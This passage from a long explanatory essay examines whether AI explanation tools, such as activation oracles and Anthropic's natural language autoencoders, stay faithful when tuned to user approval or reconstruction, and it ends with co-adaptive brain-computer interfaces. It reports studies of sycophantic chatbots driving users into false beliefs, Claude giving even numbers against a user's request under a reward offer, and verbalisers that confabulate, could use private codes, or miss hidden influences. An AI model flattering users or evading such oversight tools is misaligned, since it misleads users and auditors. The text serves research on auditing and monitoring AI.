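*e*ₜ₊₁ = *e*ₜ + α(*B*ₜ − *e*ₜ) + κ(*T* − *e*ₜ)

If the officer keeps learning, the tool's estimate and the officer's belief can both settle only at the truth, so even a weak anchor eventually gets them there, but slowly. With κ = 0.1 and the other numbers as before, the tool's estimate first drops from 8 to about 5.1 within five rounds, because the officer's belief is still far off. It doesn't return to 8 until about the fiftieth round. Developers who stopped tuning early, perhaps because approval had risen quickly, would release the tool when it was close to its least accurate.

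If the officer never changes their mind, the error is permanent. The estimate settles at

(κ*T* + α*B*) / (κ + α) = (0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 2) / 0.4 = 4.0

This is better than the 2 it would reach without an anchor, but still 6 points from the truth. To keep the estimate within 1 point, the anchor would have to pull seven times as hard as approval. A tool with an anchor can therefore still drift if developers also reward it heavily for pleasing people who won't change their minds. Another weakness of real anchors, such as Anthropic's reconstruction score, is that they measure the truth only indirectly.

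A proposal by Herman has a similar structure. It adds a penalty for the squared distance between the explanation and what the user expected. The penalty is multiplied by the user's "conviction", a number between 0 and 1 for how far they trust their own judgement over the explanation. If the rest of the objective is the squared distance between the explanation and the target model, a conviction of 1 puts the best explanation halfway between the model and what the user expected. Herman wanted to make users' influence visible so that developers could control it. But to use the penalty, developers must find out what each user believes, and any belief they miss will continue to bias the explanations unnoticed.

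Herman also proposes keeping the two tasks apart. The tool first produces the most faithful explanation it can, and only then adapts it to the user. In the loan example, this would mean setting α to zero for the estimate and letting feedback change only the wording. The diabetes system by Vineis and colleagues works roughly this way.

### Why users might prevent drift

People do respond to accuracy, which is one reason for optimism. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined 3,544 cases in which an AI disagreed with a person's first answer. People switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. This suggests that *a* is above zero, at least for answers that people can partly judge for themselves. But this result shows a preference for correct answers, and a correct answer can come with a false account of how the model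 reached it.

Users could also check explanations by predicting the model's behaviour, as Kim and colleagues suggest. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a similar test. The loan officer could change the postcode on an application and see whether the decision changed. This would quickly expose the error, with the officer supplying the anchor. But a user who finds an explanation satisfying has little reason to make the effort.

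Experts are better placed to check an explanation, but it matters what they are experts in. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the most helpful kind of explanation depended on how familiar people were with the problem. People who knew the problem did best with the model's written reasoning or a summary of it, while those who doubted that they could solve it did best with arguments for and against the AI's answer. But people can know the problem without knowing the model. A radiologist can tell whether a diagnosis is right without knowing which pixels led the network to it, and may be more attached than a beginner to the idea that the network reasons as radiologists do.

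*The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of news classification, found no strong correlation between people's expertise and how well their final judgements matched the reference labels. AI explanations made all groups more confident, even when the AI's own label was wrong. However, the measure of expertise was weak, since it included things like reading the news regularly.

People who know that a tool is tuned to please them might discount what it tells them. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this in simulations with a perfectly rational user who starts out undecided between a truth and a falsehood. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot replies with either a randomly chosen piece of evidence or whatever best supports that opinion. The more often the chatbot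 chose the flattering reply, the more often users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. When it always flattered and could invent evidence, users became that sure in half of all conversations.

Warning the user made such outcomes rarer but did not eliminate them. Restricting the chatbot to true facts did not eliminate them either, because it could still select which facts to mention. This matters for tools that only select among correct findings, like the rule-ranking system by Greco and colleagues. If a perfectly rational user can be misled, knowing about the problem is unlikely to protect ordinary users.

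A stronger objection is that users often have their own evidence, which the loan example leaves out. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people who learn from an AI while it learns from them, and who also make noisy observations of the truth. People treat the AI's view as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own beliefs twice. Let *N* be the number of people plus the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each person's view, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's view. A weight of 1 means that the other's view counts as much as one's own. The group reaches the truth if (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and settles on a false belief if it is higher.

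With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 can trap the group. For one person and one AI to be trapped, at least one side has to weight the other's view above its own. This makes a personal tool look safer than a shared one, if its user keeps making observations. But users of interpretability tools can observe what a model does and rarely have independent evidence of what it computes. They may also defer to the tool almost completely, because they consult it when they don't know the answer.

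### What the two models leave out

Both models treat faithfulness as a single number. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers can measure it only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that evaluators have to specify what an explanation should disclose and for what purpose, and gives the example of notices that tell people why a bank refused them credit. A tool could drift by one measure and improve by another, for example if tuning made it better at naming the most important factor but worse at mentioning the others.

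The loan example also has only one user. When many people rate the same tool, their independent mistakes may cancel out and leave the average belief close to the truth, but shared mistakes do not cancel. Most people learned to add by carrying the 1, so a larger group of raters would not have corrected Claude's account of its arithmetic.

Finally, the selection formula assumes that extreme values are rare. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the gap between the measure and the goal is occasionally enormous, and the largest gaps tend to occur where the goal is lowest. Selecting for higher and higher scores then drives the goal toward its minimum. Explanations might behave like this if a few were extremely satisfying for reasons unrelated to the truth, for example because they told a vivid story about what the model "wanted". Light tuning would seldom find them, so a tool could pass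 its early tests and get worse only as developers tuned it harder.

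## The case for training the tool on the model instead of the user

Tuning went wrong in the loan example because it didn't depend on what the postcode had done. Developers could instead train a tool only on the target model, leaving out users' ratings. Without those ratings, the tool cannot learn which explanations users like, but developers need another way to score explanations. Researchers have tried questions whose answers they already know, and the reconstruction score that Anthropic uses.

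### Questions with known answers

An activation oracle is a copy of the target model with extra training. It receives a written question together with some of the target model's activations, which the software adds to the oracle's own activations at marked places in the question. Karvonen and colleagues produced about a million training examples whose answers they knew. In some, the target model had instructions to adopt a personality, such as a pirate's, and the oracle had to answer questions like "What is the assistant's tone?" Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. The rest gave the oracle the activations from a short passage and asked it to predict the words just before or after that passage. Any text can supply examples of this last kind.

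The hope is that an oracle trained on these questions will also answer ones that nobody can check. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues used models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Most of their training data was ordinary chat, so that the secret would not stand out. The oracle had not been trained on activations from such models, yet it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of four auditing tasks, it matched or beat every competing method, including prompting the model. But it was often wrong, and because it had not been trained to express uncertainty, it usually gave an answer even when it had little evidence.

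Asking a direct question makes this worse. Suppose an auditor asks an oracle whether the target model thinks the user is Russian. Every question in the oracle's training had an answer, and this one's wording hints at what the answer might be. Even if the activation contains nothing on the subject, the oracle can still give a plausible answer based on the question and its general knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw this in oracles they trained. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle explained the assistant's answer with an invented story about memorable brand names. Simply rewording a question also changed the oracles' scores by around 10%.

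So users' expectations can shape an oracle's answers through the questions they ask, even if no user ever rates an answer. A description written without a question is better evidence, because if it mentions Russian, the auditor cannot have suggested it.

### Rebuilding the activation

Researchers can write only training questions whose answers they can find out themselves. The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic published in May 2026, doesn't need those answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first run text through the target model and record an activation, *h*, from one layer at one point in the text. For the main Claude versions, they chose a layer two-thirds of the way through the model.

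The verbaliser is a copy of the target model. It receives *h* in place of a word, inside a prompt that asks for a description, and writes four or five short snippets of text. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that *h* came from. It reads the snippets without seeing *h* and produces its best guess, *ĥ*. The reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between the two:

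loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Training updates both models at once to reduce this loss. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that led the reconstructor to better guesses more likely. The reconstructor learns to turn those descriptions into more accurate guesses.

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which compares the loss with what they would get by ignoring the description and always guessing the average activation:

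fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / (loss from guessing the average)

For example, if guessing the average gave a loss of 0.5 and the reconstructor's loss was 0.15, the fraction would be 0.7. Perfect reconstruction would give 1.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a "warm start", in which both models learn from pairs of activations and written summaries of the text. This usually brings the fraction to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8, with each doubling of the training steps adding roughly the same amount.

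### What reconstruction improved

The descriptions became more informative during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests in which they could predict something the activation should contain, and scores rose for all three Claude models they studied. Some gains were small, such as Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they show that the tool improved with training, but not that it finds things other methods would miss.

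The cases are more convincing when a description led researchers to something they could confirm another way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and before anything in the prompt plausibly pointed to it. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

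In another case, the model was writing a couplet and the description mentioned a plan to end it with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead.

The verbalisers made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat throughout training, while their writing got steadily worse. A description can become more useful without becoming more accurate if its true and false claims increase in the same proportion.

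Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had reason to expect training to favour true claims. When they deleted claims from descriptions one at a time, deleting true claims made the reconstruction worse than deleting false ones did. But among the false claims, deleting those related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. If a text is about a Korean dynasty and the description names the wrong king, the name is still evidence to the reconstructor that the text is about Korean history. The results also varied so much that the reconstructor is at best a weak check on any single claim.

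### Where people's taste comes back in

The reconstruction loss doesn't require readable text. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the tool's own score, the fraction of variance explained, went up. People decided that the text was useless as an explanation despite the higher score. The researchers introduced the warm start because of those runs.

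Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries for the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prompted it to say which features a language model would use to predict the next words, and what the model must be "thinking about" where the text stopped. They say the prompt "deliberately leads the witness", because they wanted the verbaliser to start from something close to its eventual task. They accept that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. To limit these biases, they used mostly ordinary text instead of conversations, where Opus might have second-guessed an assistant's motives. The summaries' style of short paragraphs under bold headings lasted through the rest of training.

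A penalty then keeps the verbaliser close to that starting point. It lowers the verbaliser's score more the further its choice of words moves from what it would have written just after the warm start. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the warm start and this penalty keep the descriptions in fluent English.

Developers also choose the tool's settings. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained just before the middle of one model mentioned that model's planted objective, while those from autoencoders trained at a later layer did not. Removing a logarithm from the reward formula seemed to make the writing clearer at the same reconstruction quality, but also to slow training. Writing gets worse as reconstruction improves, so whoever chooses which checkpoint to release has to weigh one against the other. A few such decisions put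 much less pressure on a tool than thousands of user ratings would, but they affect every description it writes. A developer who chooses a version because its output is more convincing is acting on an approval signal.

Two researchers measured how much the warm start matters by changing the summaries and retraining an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. First they added the same sentence to every summary, declaring that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, about an eighth of the way through training. They then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the summaries in a way that would be hard to remove. After 100 steps, 9% of the descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps only 0.6% did.

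False summaries were much harder to undo. The researchers told Claude to make every statement about the text untrue, trained one autoencoder on the results and compared it with a normal one. Another Claude model judged what share of each verbaliser's claims were plausible, meaning true of the text:

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
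| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders had almost the same reconstruction score, although one was about ten times as accurate as the other. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites this result as evidence that training for reconstruction does not by itself select explanations that readers can take at face value. One likely reason for the similar scores is that Claude usually quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when it was supposed to write falsehoods, and reconstruction depends heavily on those words. An autoencoder trained on only the final paragraph of each summary still scored 0.67.

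These results suggest that the anchor removes human preferences that don't help the reconstructor, such as a fondness for Carthage, but not falsehoods that vary with the text, because the reconstructor can learn to use them. The normal autoencoder's accuracy also fell by almost two-thirds during reinforcement learning, with no user involved. But the experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, and Anthropic's verbalisers for Claude are more accurate.

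### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the criterion itself is the problem. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor only needs enough information to identify it, and a wrong description can supply that. In a well-known example from the philosophy of language, someone at a party can pick out the right guest from "the man drinking a martini" even if his glass contains water.

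Šekrst and Geld also offer a weaker reading of one of Anthropic's experiments. Under a prompt offering a reward for even numbers, Claude gave them although the user had asked for odd ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of Claude's activation so that even numbers were penalised, converted the edit into a change in the activation, and found that Claude gave odd numbers more often. They took this as evidence that the description had captured Claude's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may have acted like a new instruction. The experiment shows that the activation affects Claude's choice, but the activation could contain a belief, a record of the prompt or a leaning toward certain answers, and the edit would shift Claude's answers in each case.

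Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how often claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. They trained autoencoders for three open models with Anthropic's method, and used a separate language model to split each description into claims and check them against the text. After training, the rate was 78–84% for these autoencoders and 76–93% for four that Anthropic had released. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three different wrong names.

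The same descriptions were still useful. A language model given only the description picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

Unlike Anthropic, Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They studied smaller models and used a different judge, so both findings may be right. Their measure may also be too strict for this purpose, because the judge could count a correct description of what the model was planning to write as unsupported if the text did not imply it.

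They also show mathematically that the loss can ignore true information. Training rescales every activation to a length of 1, so only its direction matters. For a given description, the lowest average loss the reconstructor can reach is

2 − 2‖*μ*‖

where *μ* is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. These directions cancel out, so *μ* is zero and the lowest loss is 2. A description that correctly says "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but east and west also cancel out, and the lowest loss is still 2. The verbaliser gains nothing by including the fact.

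Lek and colleagues' remedy, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation along with the description, and asks it to remove the blur. If the blurred copy could be pointing either north or east, knowing that it is "east or west" now settles the matter, so training can reward the fact. This reduced unsupported claims with little loss of usefulness:

| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard method | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Correct continuations, standard method | Correct continuations, Flow-NLA |
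|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 96.0% | 95.4% |

Most claims were still unsupported. A better anchor helps, but this one also rewards whatever makes the activation easier to predict, true or not.

### Whose knowledge the description contains

Even a true description may contain little information about the target model. A verbaliser is itself a language model with broad knowledge of the world. If it can infer the target model's input text from the activation, it can answer questions about that text from its own knowledge.

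*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two older kinds of verbaliser. One, Patchscopes, needs no training, and the other, LIT, learns from questions and answers much as an oracle does. The questions asked for facts about things the target model had just read about, such as a country's currency. For comparison, an ordinary copy of the same model answered the questions from the original text, without activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the text-only copy both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes 38%. With Ministral 8B, the text-only copy scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. High scores on such tests therefore don't show that a verbaliser has learned anything about the target model.

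Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to recover the original text from the activations, then gave the recovered text to an ordinary model. On most topics this did about as well as LIT. In a further experiment, the verbaliser and the target model contained different information, and the verbaliser often reported its own. This would matter most in an audit, because a verbaliser might give the ordinary answer and hide something false or unusual that the target model had learned.

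Tests with planted facts show that verbalisers can do better than this. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favourite food, then gave an oracle the activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name. The oracle had learned from the original models, so it could not have known the facts. It still answered about 14% of the questions correctly for the open models, compared with about 5% for a copy without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle answered 35% correctly.

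Autoencoders can pass a similar test. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for 12 models with secret words, verbalisers trained only on the original models named the word at 14–27% of text positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues had a verbaliser describe how such a model's activations differed from the original's. This revealed the secret word for most of the models. After further reinforcement learning on such differences, the verbaliser did better still on models left out of that training.

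Verbalisers can report some things that are in neither the text nor their own knowledge, but a secret word is much simpler to report than a plan or a motive. Auditors also cannot assume that training a verbaliser on the model under investigation will make it better at reading that model. Bersia and Gaintseva found that this training can leave the verbaliser unable to name the concept the model is hiding.

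### Private codes

The verbaliser and reconstructor train together, so they could also develop a private language. Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can rule this out. Let *V* be the verbaliser, *R* the reconstructor and *s* any reversible way of swapping one text for another. If the verbaliser applies the swap and the reconstructor undoes it before reading, then

*R*(*s*⁻¹(*s*(*V*(*h*)))) = *R*(*V*(*h*))

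Every reconstruction, and therefore every score, stays the same. But if the swap exchanges "honest" and "deceptive", a person reading the descriptions would learn the opposite of the truth.

Private codes seem to be a minor problem so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction suffered only slightly, even though these changes should have destroyed any secret meaning in the words. Denamganaï gave each verbaliser's descriptions to a reconstructor that had never trained with it. For Qwen2.5-7B, this made no clear difference in telling true statements from false ones. Gemma-3-12B's own reconstructor was better by about 12 percentage points, but this advantage reversed when the true statements were worded differently.

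Denamganaï's other experiments are more worrying. For each of about 95 real conversations, a language model wrote short true statements and then up to eight false versions of each, with one or two details changed. Another language model tried to pick the true version using only the verbaliser's description. A score of 0% meant that the description helped no more than one from a different conversation, and 100% meant that the model always picked the true version. The model scored 12% with descriptions for Qwen and about 25% with those for Gemma, compared with 92–100% when it read the conversation itself. Yet the descriptions could usually be matched to the conversations they came from, as we would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument.

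This test is partly unfair to the verbaliser, which received a single activation from near the end of each conversation. A simple classifier working directly from Qwen's activations scored only 17%, so the activations may have lacked much of the detail the verbaliser was tested on.

A further experiment avoids that objection. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, for example that a Stanford professor favoured answer D. Denamganaï also asked the questions without the hint to check whether it had changed the answer. A simple classifier could detect from the activations whether it had, so the information was available, but the verbalisers' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and no method that relied on them scored above 8%. People would most want a verbaliser for this kind of fact, because the conversation does not reveal it. The experiment covers only two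 small models and one kind of hidden influence.

### What defenders reply

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge confabulation and respond mainly with advice on how to use the tool. They recommend reading descriptions for themes instead of relying on single claims. In their tests, general claims about a text's subject were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several points in the text were more often true than isolated ones. Anthropic also tries to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them. On this view, people use a verbaliser to find things to investigate, and a false lead wastes some time but does little harm.

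They also respond to the worry that a verbaliser merely copies out its input. A description has room for fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words), and the training texts can be longer, so the verbaliser cannot simply repeat them. Because the rate of false claims stayed flat in their runs, they also think it less likely that reinforcement learning directly encourages confabulation. The results from Lek and colleagues weaken this second argument, at least for smaller models.

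Reading for themes is sensible advice, but it relies partly on the user's judgement. In a text full of wrong details, readers may notice the themes they already expected. Counting how often a claim recurs reduces this bias, since two people with different expectations should get the same count.

Confirming a description by another method is a stronger safeguard. In an example Šekrst and Geld take from earlier Anthropic research, a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas and replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If their explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed that way. But such tests take a lot of work for each prompt, which is much of the reason people want a verbaliser. People who have only read that the tool turns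 "Claude's thoughts into text", as Anthropic's announcement puts it, may not realise that they need a second test. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator could treat a description as testimony, or treat the absence of a suspicious description as proof of innocence.

These tools at least fail differently from tools that drift. Tuning to approval would probably make explanations more pleasant to read whether or not they were true, whereas training for reconstruction made them harder to read. Developers will want to fix that, and an obvious way is to reward the descriptions that people find clearest. But that would add an approval signal to a tool whose reconstruction training, on the evidence so far, only weakly favours true claims over false ones.

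## Whether anyone can tell which learner produced the improvement

If users get better results after developers add their feedback to a verbaliser, the tool may have improved, but the users have also been practising. Brain-computer interface researchers have faced this problem for years, because most of their studies report how often the decoder picks the right command, which can rise when either the user or the decoder improves.

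### Higher accuracy from a weaker signal

In an experiment with an adaptive spelling system, ten people wrote by imagining movements while the software kept refitting its decoder. Most became more accurate, but on average their brain patterns for the different imagined movements became harder to tell apart, and the researchers attributed the gain entirely to the refitted decoder. Perdikis, Tonin and colleagues (2018) cite this earlier result of theirs in *The Cybathlon BCI race* to argue that rising accuracy does not show that a user has learned anything.

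An invented example shows how accuracy can rise while the signal gets worse. A decoder reads one feature of the brain signal, which averages 4 when the user imagines moving their hands and 6 when they imagine moving their feet. Single readings vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. The decoder calls any reading above a cutoff "feet". The best cutoff is 5, but the decoder starts with 7, left over from another day, and so misses most of the foot movements. A week later the software has moved the cutoff to 5, while the user's averages have drifted closer together, to 4.2 and 5.8. Accuracy for each combination of user and decoder would be:

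| | Old cutoff (7) | New cutoff (5) |
|---|---|---|
| User's brain patterns at the start | 58% | 84% |
| User's brain patterns a week later | 56% | 79% |

A study that reports only accuracy would show just the rise from 58% to 79%, which looks like a user learning to use the tool. The other two figures show that the new cutoff produced all of the improvement and that the user's change slightly reduced accuracy. Nobody can assign each learner a fixed share of the result, because the user's change lowered accuracy by 2 points with the old cutoff and by 5 with the new one.

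Engineers can estimate the missing figures by running an old decoder on new recordings. This is only an approximation, because users react to the decoder they are using and would have produced different brain activity with another.

Researchers can also measure the signal before it reaches the decoder. A separability score compares the distance between the averages for two mental tasks with the spread of readings around them. In the example, the distance shrinks from 2 to 1.6 and the spread stays the same, so separability falls. Moving the cutoff cannot change the score, because the calculation doesn't use it. Researchers have to score the same features throughout, since software that keeps choosing new features could raise the score by itself.

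Some of the same researchers saw a similar mismatch when people trained for up to ten sessions before steering a telepresence robot. Accuracy rose on average, but the gains did not correspond to changes in separability. Most of the improvement seemed to come from better settings for the decoder and the robot.

### Users who did learn

Perdikis and colleagues trained two men with tetraplegia for the 2016 Cybathlon, an international competition for people who use assistive technology, and found that the men themselves learned. Each man controlled an avatar in a virtual race by imagining movements of both hands or both feet. Correct commands sped the avatar up and wrong ones slowed it down. The researchers recalibrated each man's decoder only twice in several months, so it stayed the same for long stretches.

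Separability rose gradually for both men and kept rising after the last recalibration. In races where it was higher, commands also tended to be more accurate (correlations of 0.56 and 0.37) and finishing times tended to be shorter (−0.39 and −0.29). Between the first four and last four racing sessions, one man's average time fell from 139 to 117 seconds and the other's from 146 to 118. An avatar would have taken 162 seconds with no commands and 54 with perfect control.

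Accuracy alone would have exaggerated how much the first man learned. His accuracy rose from 54% to 94%, but he started with a decoder that used three mental commands and worked badly. The team changed to two commands and tried different ways of producing the third action that the game required. He averaged 130 seconds in his last ten races with one method and 112 seconds in his first ten with another, which he had helped to design. Some of his improvement therefore came from changes to the game's controls rather than from either learner.

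At the competition, this man set the record of 90 seconds in the qualifying round, then took 190 seconds in the final a few hours later and came fourth of four. The race times could not have shown whether the man or the decoder had failed, but the recordings showed that the brain pattern for imagined hand movements, which the decoder relied on, had disappeared. His teammate, whose pattern held, won.

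The study had only two users and no control group. Perdikis and colleagues treat the rival teams as a rough substitute, arguing that those teams concentrated on the decoder and did less to help their users learn. But only six of the ten teams they asked answered the questionnaire, and the teams also had different users. The study is good evidence that these two men learned, but much weaker evidence that their learning explains the team's win.

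*Neural correlates of user learning during long-term BCI training* (Tortora, Beraldo and colleagues, 2022) describes another competitor, who won gold in both 2019 and 2020. He didn't use a BCI for almost a year between the two events, then trained for about six weeks with the previous year's decoder before the researchers recalibrated it. Any progress in those weeks therefore could not have come from the decoder. The researchers found that changes in his brain pattern for each imagined movement tracked his skill better than conventional measures did, especially after the break.

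The engineers recalibrated when at least two of three things happened: his brain patterns shifted, his accuracy fell below 75%, or he said control had become difficult. That makes sense for a team that wants to win, but it makes it harder to compare results from before and after. If engineers recalibrate after a run of bad days, some of the improvement that follows would probably have happened anyway.

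Newer methods try to measure the user's skill while the system adapts. *Towards subject-centered co-adaptive brain-computer interfaces based on backward optimal transport* (Peterson, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that adjusts the data from each session while assessing the user's skill, and gives the user feedback based on how they are currently producing the signal.

### Changing the decoder to see how people respond

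All these studies let the decoder change when it seemed useful. In *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues instead varied the decoder's adaptation to test its effect on the user.

Fourteen people used a cursor to follow a target that moved unpredictably around a screen. They controlled the cursor by tensing a forearm, where 64 electrodes on the skin picked up muscle activity. Although the experiment involved no brain recordings, it had the same two learners and could include more people than a study of implants.

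Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, a doctoral thesis, gives the method in full. Each person completed 16 trials of five minutes. The decoder began every trial with random weights, so at first the cursor was hard to control, and the software updated it about every 20 seconds. At each update, the software worked out which decoder would have had the lowest cost over the previous 20 seconds:

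cost = tracking error + λ × (size of the decoder's weights)²

It then blended this decoder with the current one. The blend kept three-quarters of the current decoder in the slow condition and a quarter in the fast condition. The penalty λ was either 100 or 1,000. A higher penalty leads to smaller weights, so the same muscle activity moves the cursor less.

Tracking improved more with slow updates. Fast updates also seemed to interfere with the users' learning, since the researchers' estimates of each person's strategy changed less over a trial. Madduri suggests the decoder may have changed too fast for people to keep up.

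The penalty had no detectable effect on how much tracking improved, but it affected how people controlled the cursor. With the high penalty, the cursor moved more slowly and users appeared to work harder. When the decoder amplified their muscle activity more, some users relaxed and kept the cursor at about the same speed, others made the same effort and let it move faster, and the rest did some of each. Tracking error alone would not have revealed these differences.

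The best evidence that the users learned comes from comparing the first eight trials with the last eight. Both blocks used the same eight combinations of settings, and the decoder started from scratch in each trial, yet errors in the middle and at the end of trials were lower in the second block. Something about the users had changed, unless the electrodes had settled into better contact with the skin.

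Madduri also reports that the muscle activity of all 14 participants changed significantly between the first and last 30 seconds of a trial. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test checks whether the size of the change is greater than zero. A size can't be negative, so random variation alone would tend to produce a positive result.

### What the estimates can identify

To estimate each person's strategy, the researchers fitted a regression to each 20-second stretch between updates. Let *u* be the muscle activity and *x* the information on the screen, namely the target's position and velocity and the cursor's errors in both. The regression looks for the set of weights, *E*, that best predicts one from the other:

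*Ê* = the *E* that minimises the sum of (*u* − *Ex*)²

Muscle activity rebuilt from the estimates accounted for 72% of the variation in the cursor's actual position and 75% of the variation in its velocity. The researchers took changes in *Ê* from one stretch to the next as a sign that the user had adapted.

Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, replies that one cannot generally tell from the regression what the user is doing. Waggoner proves this by constructing two users who behave differently but produce exactly the same estimates. One user never changes strategy, while the other departs from that strategy in ways that cancel out within each stretch.

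For example, one person might always respond to an error of 1 cm with 1 unit of muscle activity. Another might respond with 1.5 units for the first ten seconds and 0.5 for the next ten. If the errors are about the same size in both halves, the regression gives 1 for both people.

Different users can also produce the same estimates when two things on the screen always change together. For example, while the cursor is still, its velocity error equals the target's velocity, so no regression on data from that period could show which of the two the user was reacting to.

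This proof shows that a changing user can look constant. But the researchers' conclusions depend more on the opposite mistake, in which a constant user seems to change. Waggoner argues that this can happen too, because a changing decoder alters the situations the user faces, but the proof does not demonstrate it. If people always responded in exact proportion to what was on the screen, and any random muscle activity was unrelated to what they saw, the regression would on average recover the same weights in every situation.

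Real people probably don't meet those conditions. Suppose someone's muscle activity rises by 1 unit per centimetre of error up to 5 cm, then levels off because they cannot or will not tense any harder. When the errors are 10 cm to either side, the regression gives 0.5 units of activity per centimetre. Once a better decoder has cut the errors to 4 cm, it gives 1 unit per centimetre. The estimate doubles even though the person is still following the same rule. Random activity can also distort the estimate, because a twitch moves the cursor and changes what the person sees next.

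Waggoner's argument limits what we can conclude about the users from the experiment, but it doesn't undermine the results for the user and decoder together. The researchers measured tracking error and cursor speed directly, and both depended on how the decoder adapted. The argument casts doubt on the findings that rest on *Ê*: that fast updates made people change their strategy less, and that a high penalty made them work harder. The improvement between blocks doesn't depend on the regression, but it cannot show what people learned.

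Which learner produced the improvement matters for some proposed uses. Gillam (2026), in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, quotes Sam Burden, a senior author of the study, on the possibility of rehabilitation devices that draw out muscle activity people find hard to produce on instruction. A therapist would need to know that the patient's own movements had changed, not just that the patient and the device were doing better together.

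Waggoner's main remedy is to add small random changes to the decoder during use:

decoder in use = adapted decoder + random change

Because the change is random, the user's learning cannot have caused it. It also exposes the user to varied errors throughout the session, including late on, when a well-fitted decoder would otherwise leave few large ones. Researchers can then compare how the user responds to the same kind of error early and late, and if the response differs, the user has changed. The drawbacks are that control is slightly worse and that users might learn to cope with the random changes themselves.

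Waggoner also suggests modelling the user's learning as a hidden state, with limits on how it can change, or running longer experiments that restart the decoder less often. Longer runs would help separate lasting changes from temporary ones. But the restarts made the comparison between blocks informative, so an experiment without them would need another way to show that the decoder did not cause the improvement.

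### Words the brain signal did not supply

In a speech interface, a language model can contribute to the improvement as well. The decoder estimates how well each possible sentence fits the brain signal, and the language model estimates how likely anyone would be to say it. A simple system multiplies the two:

score of a sentence = fit to the brain signal × likelihood in ordinary language

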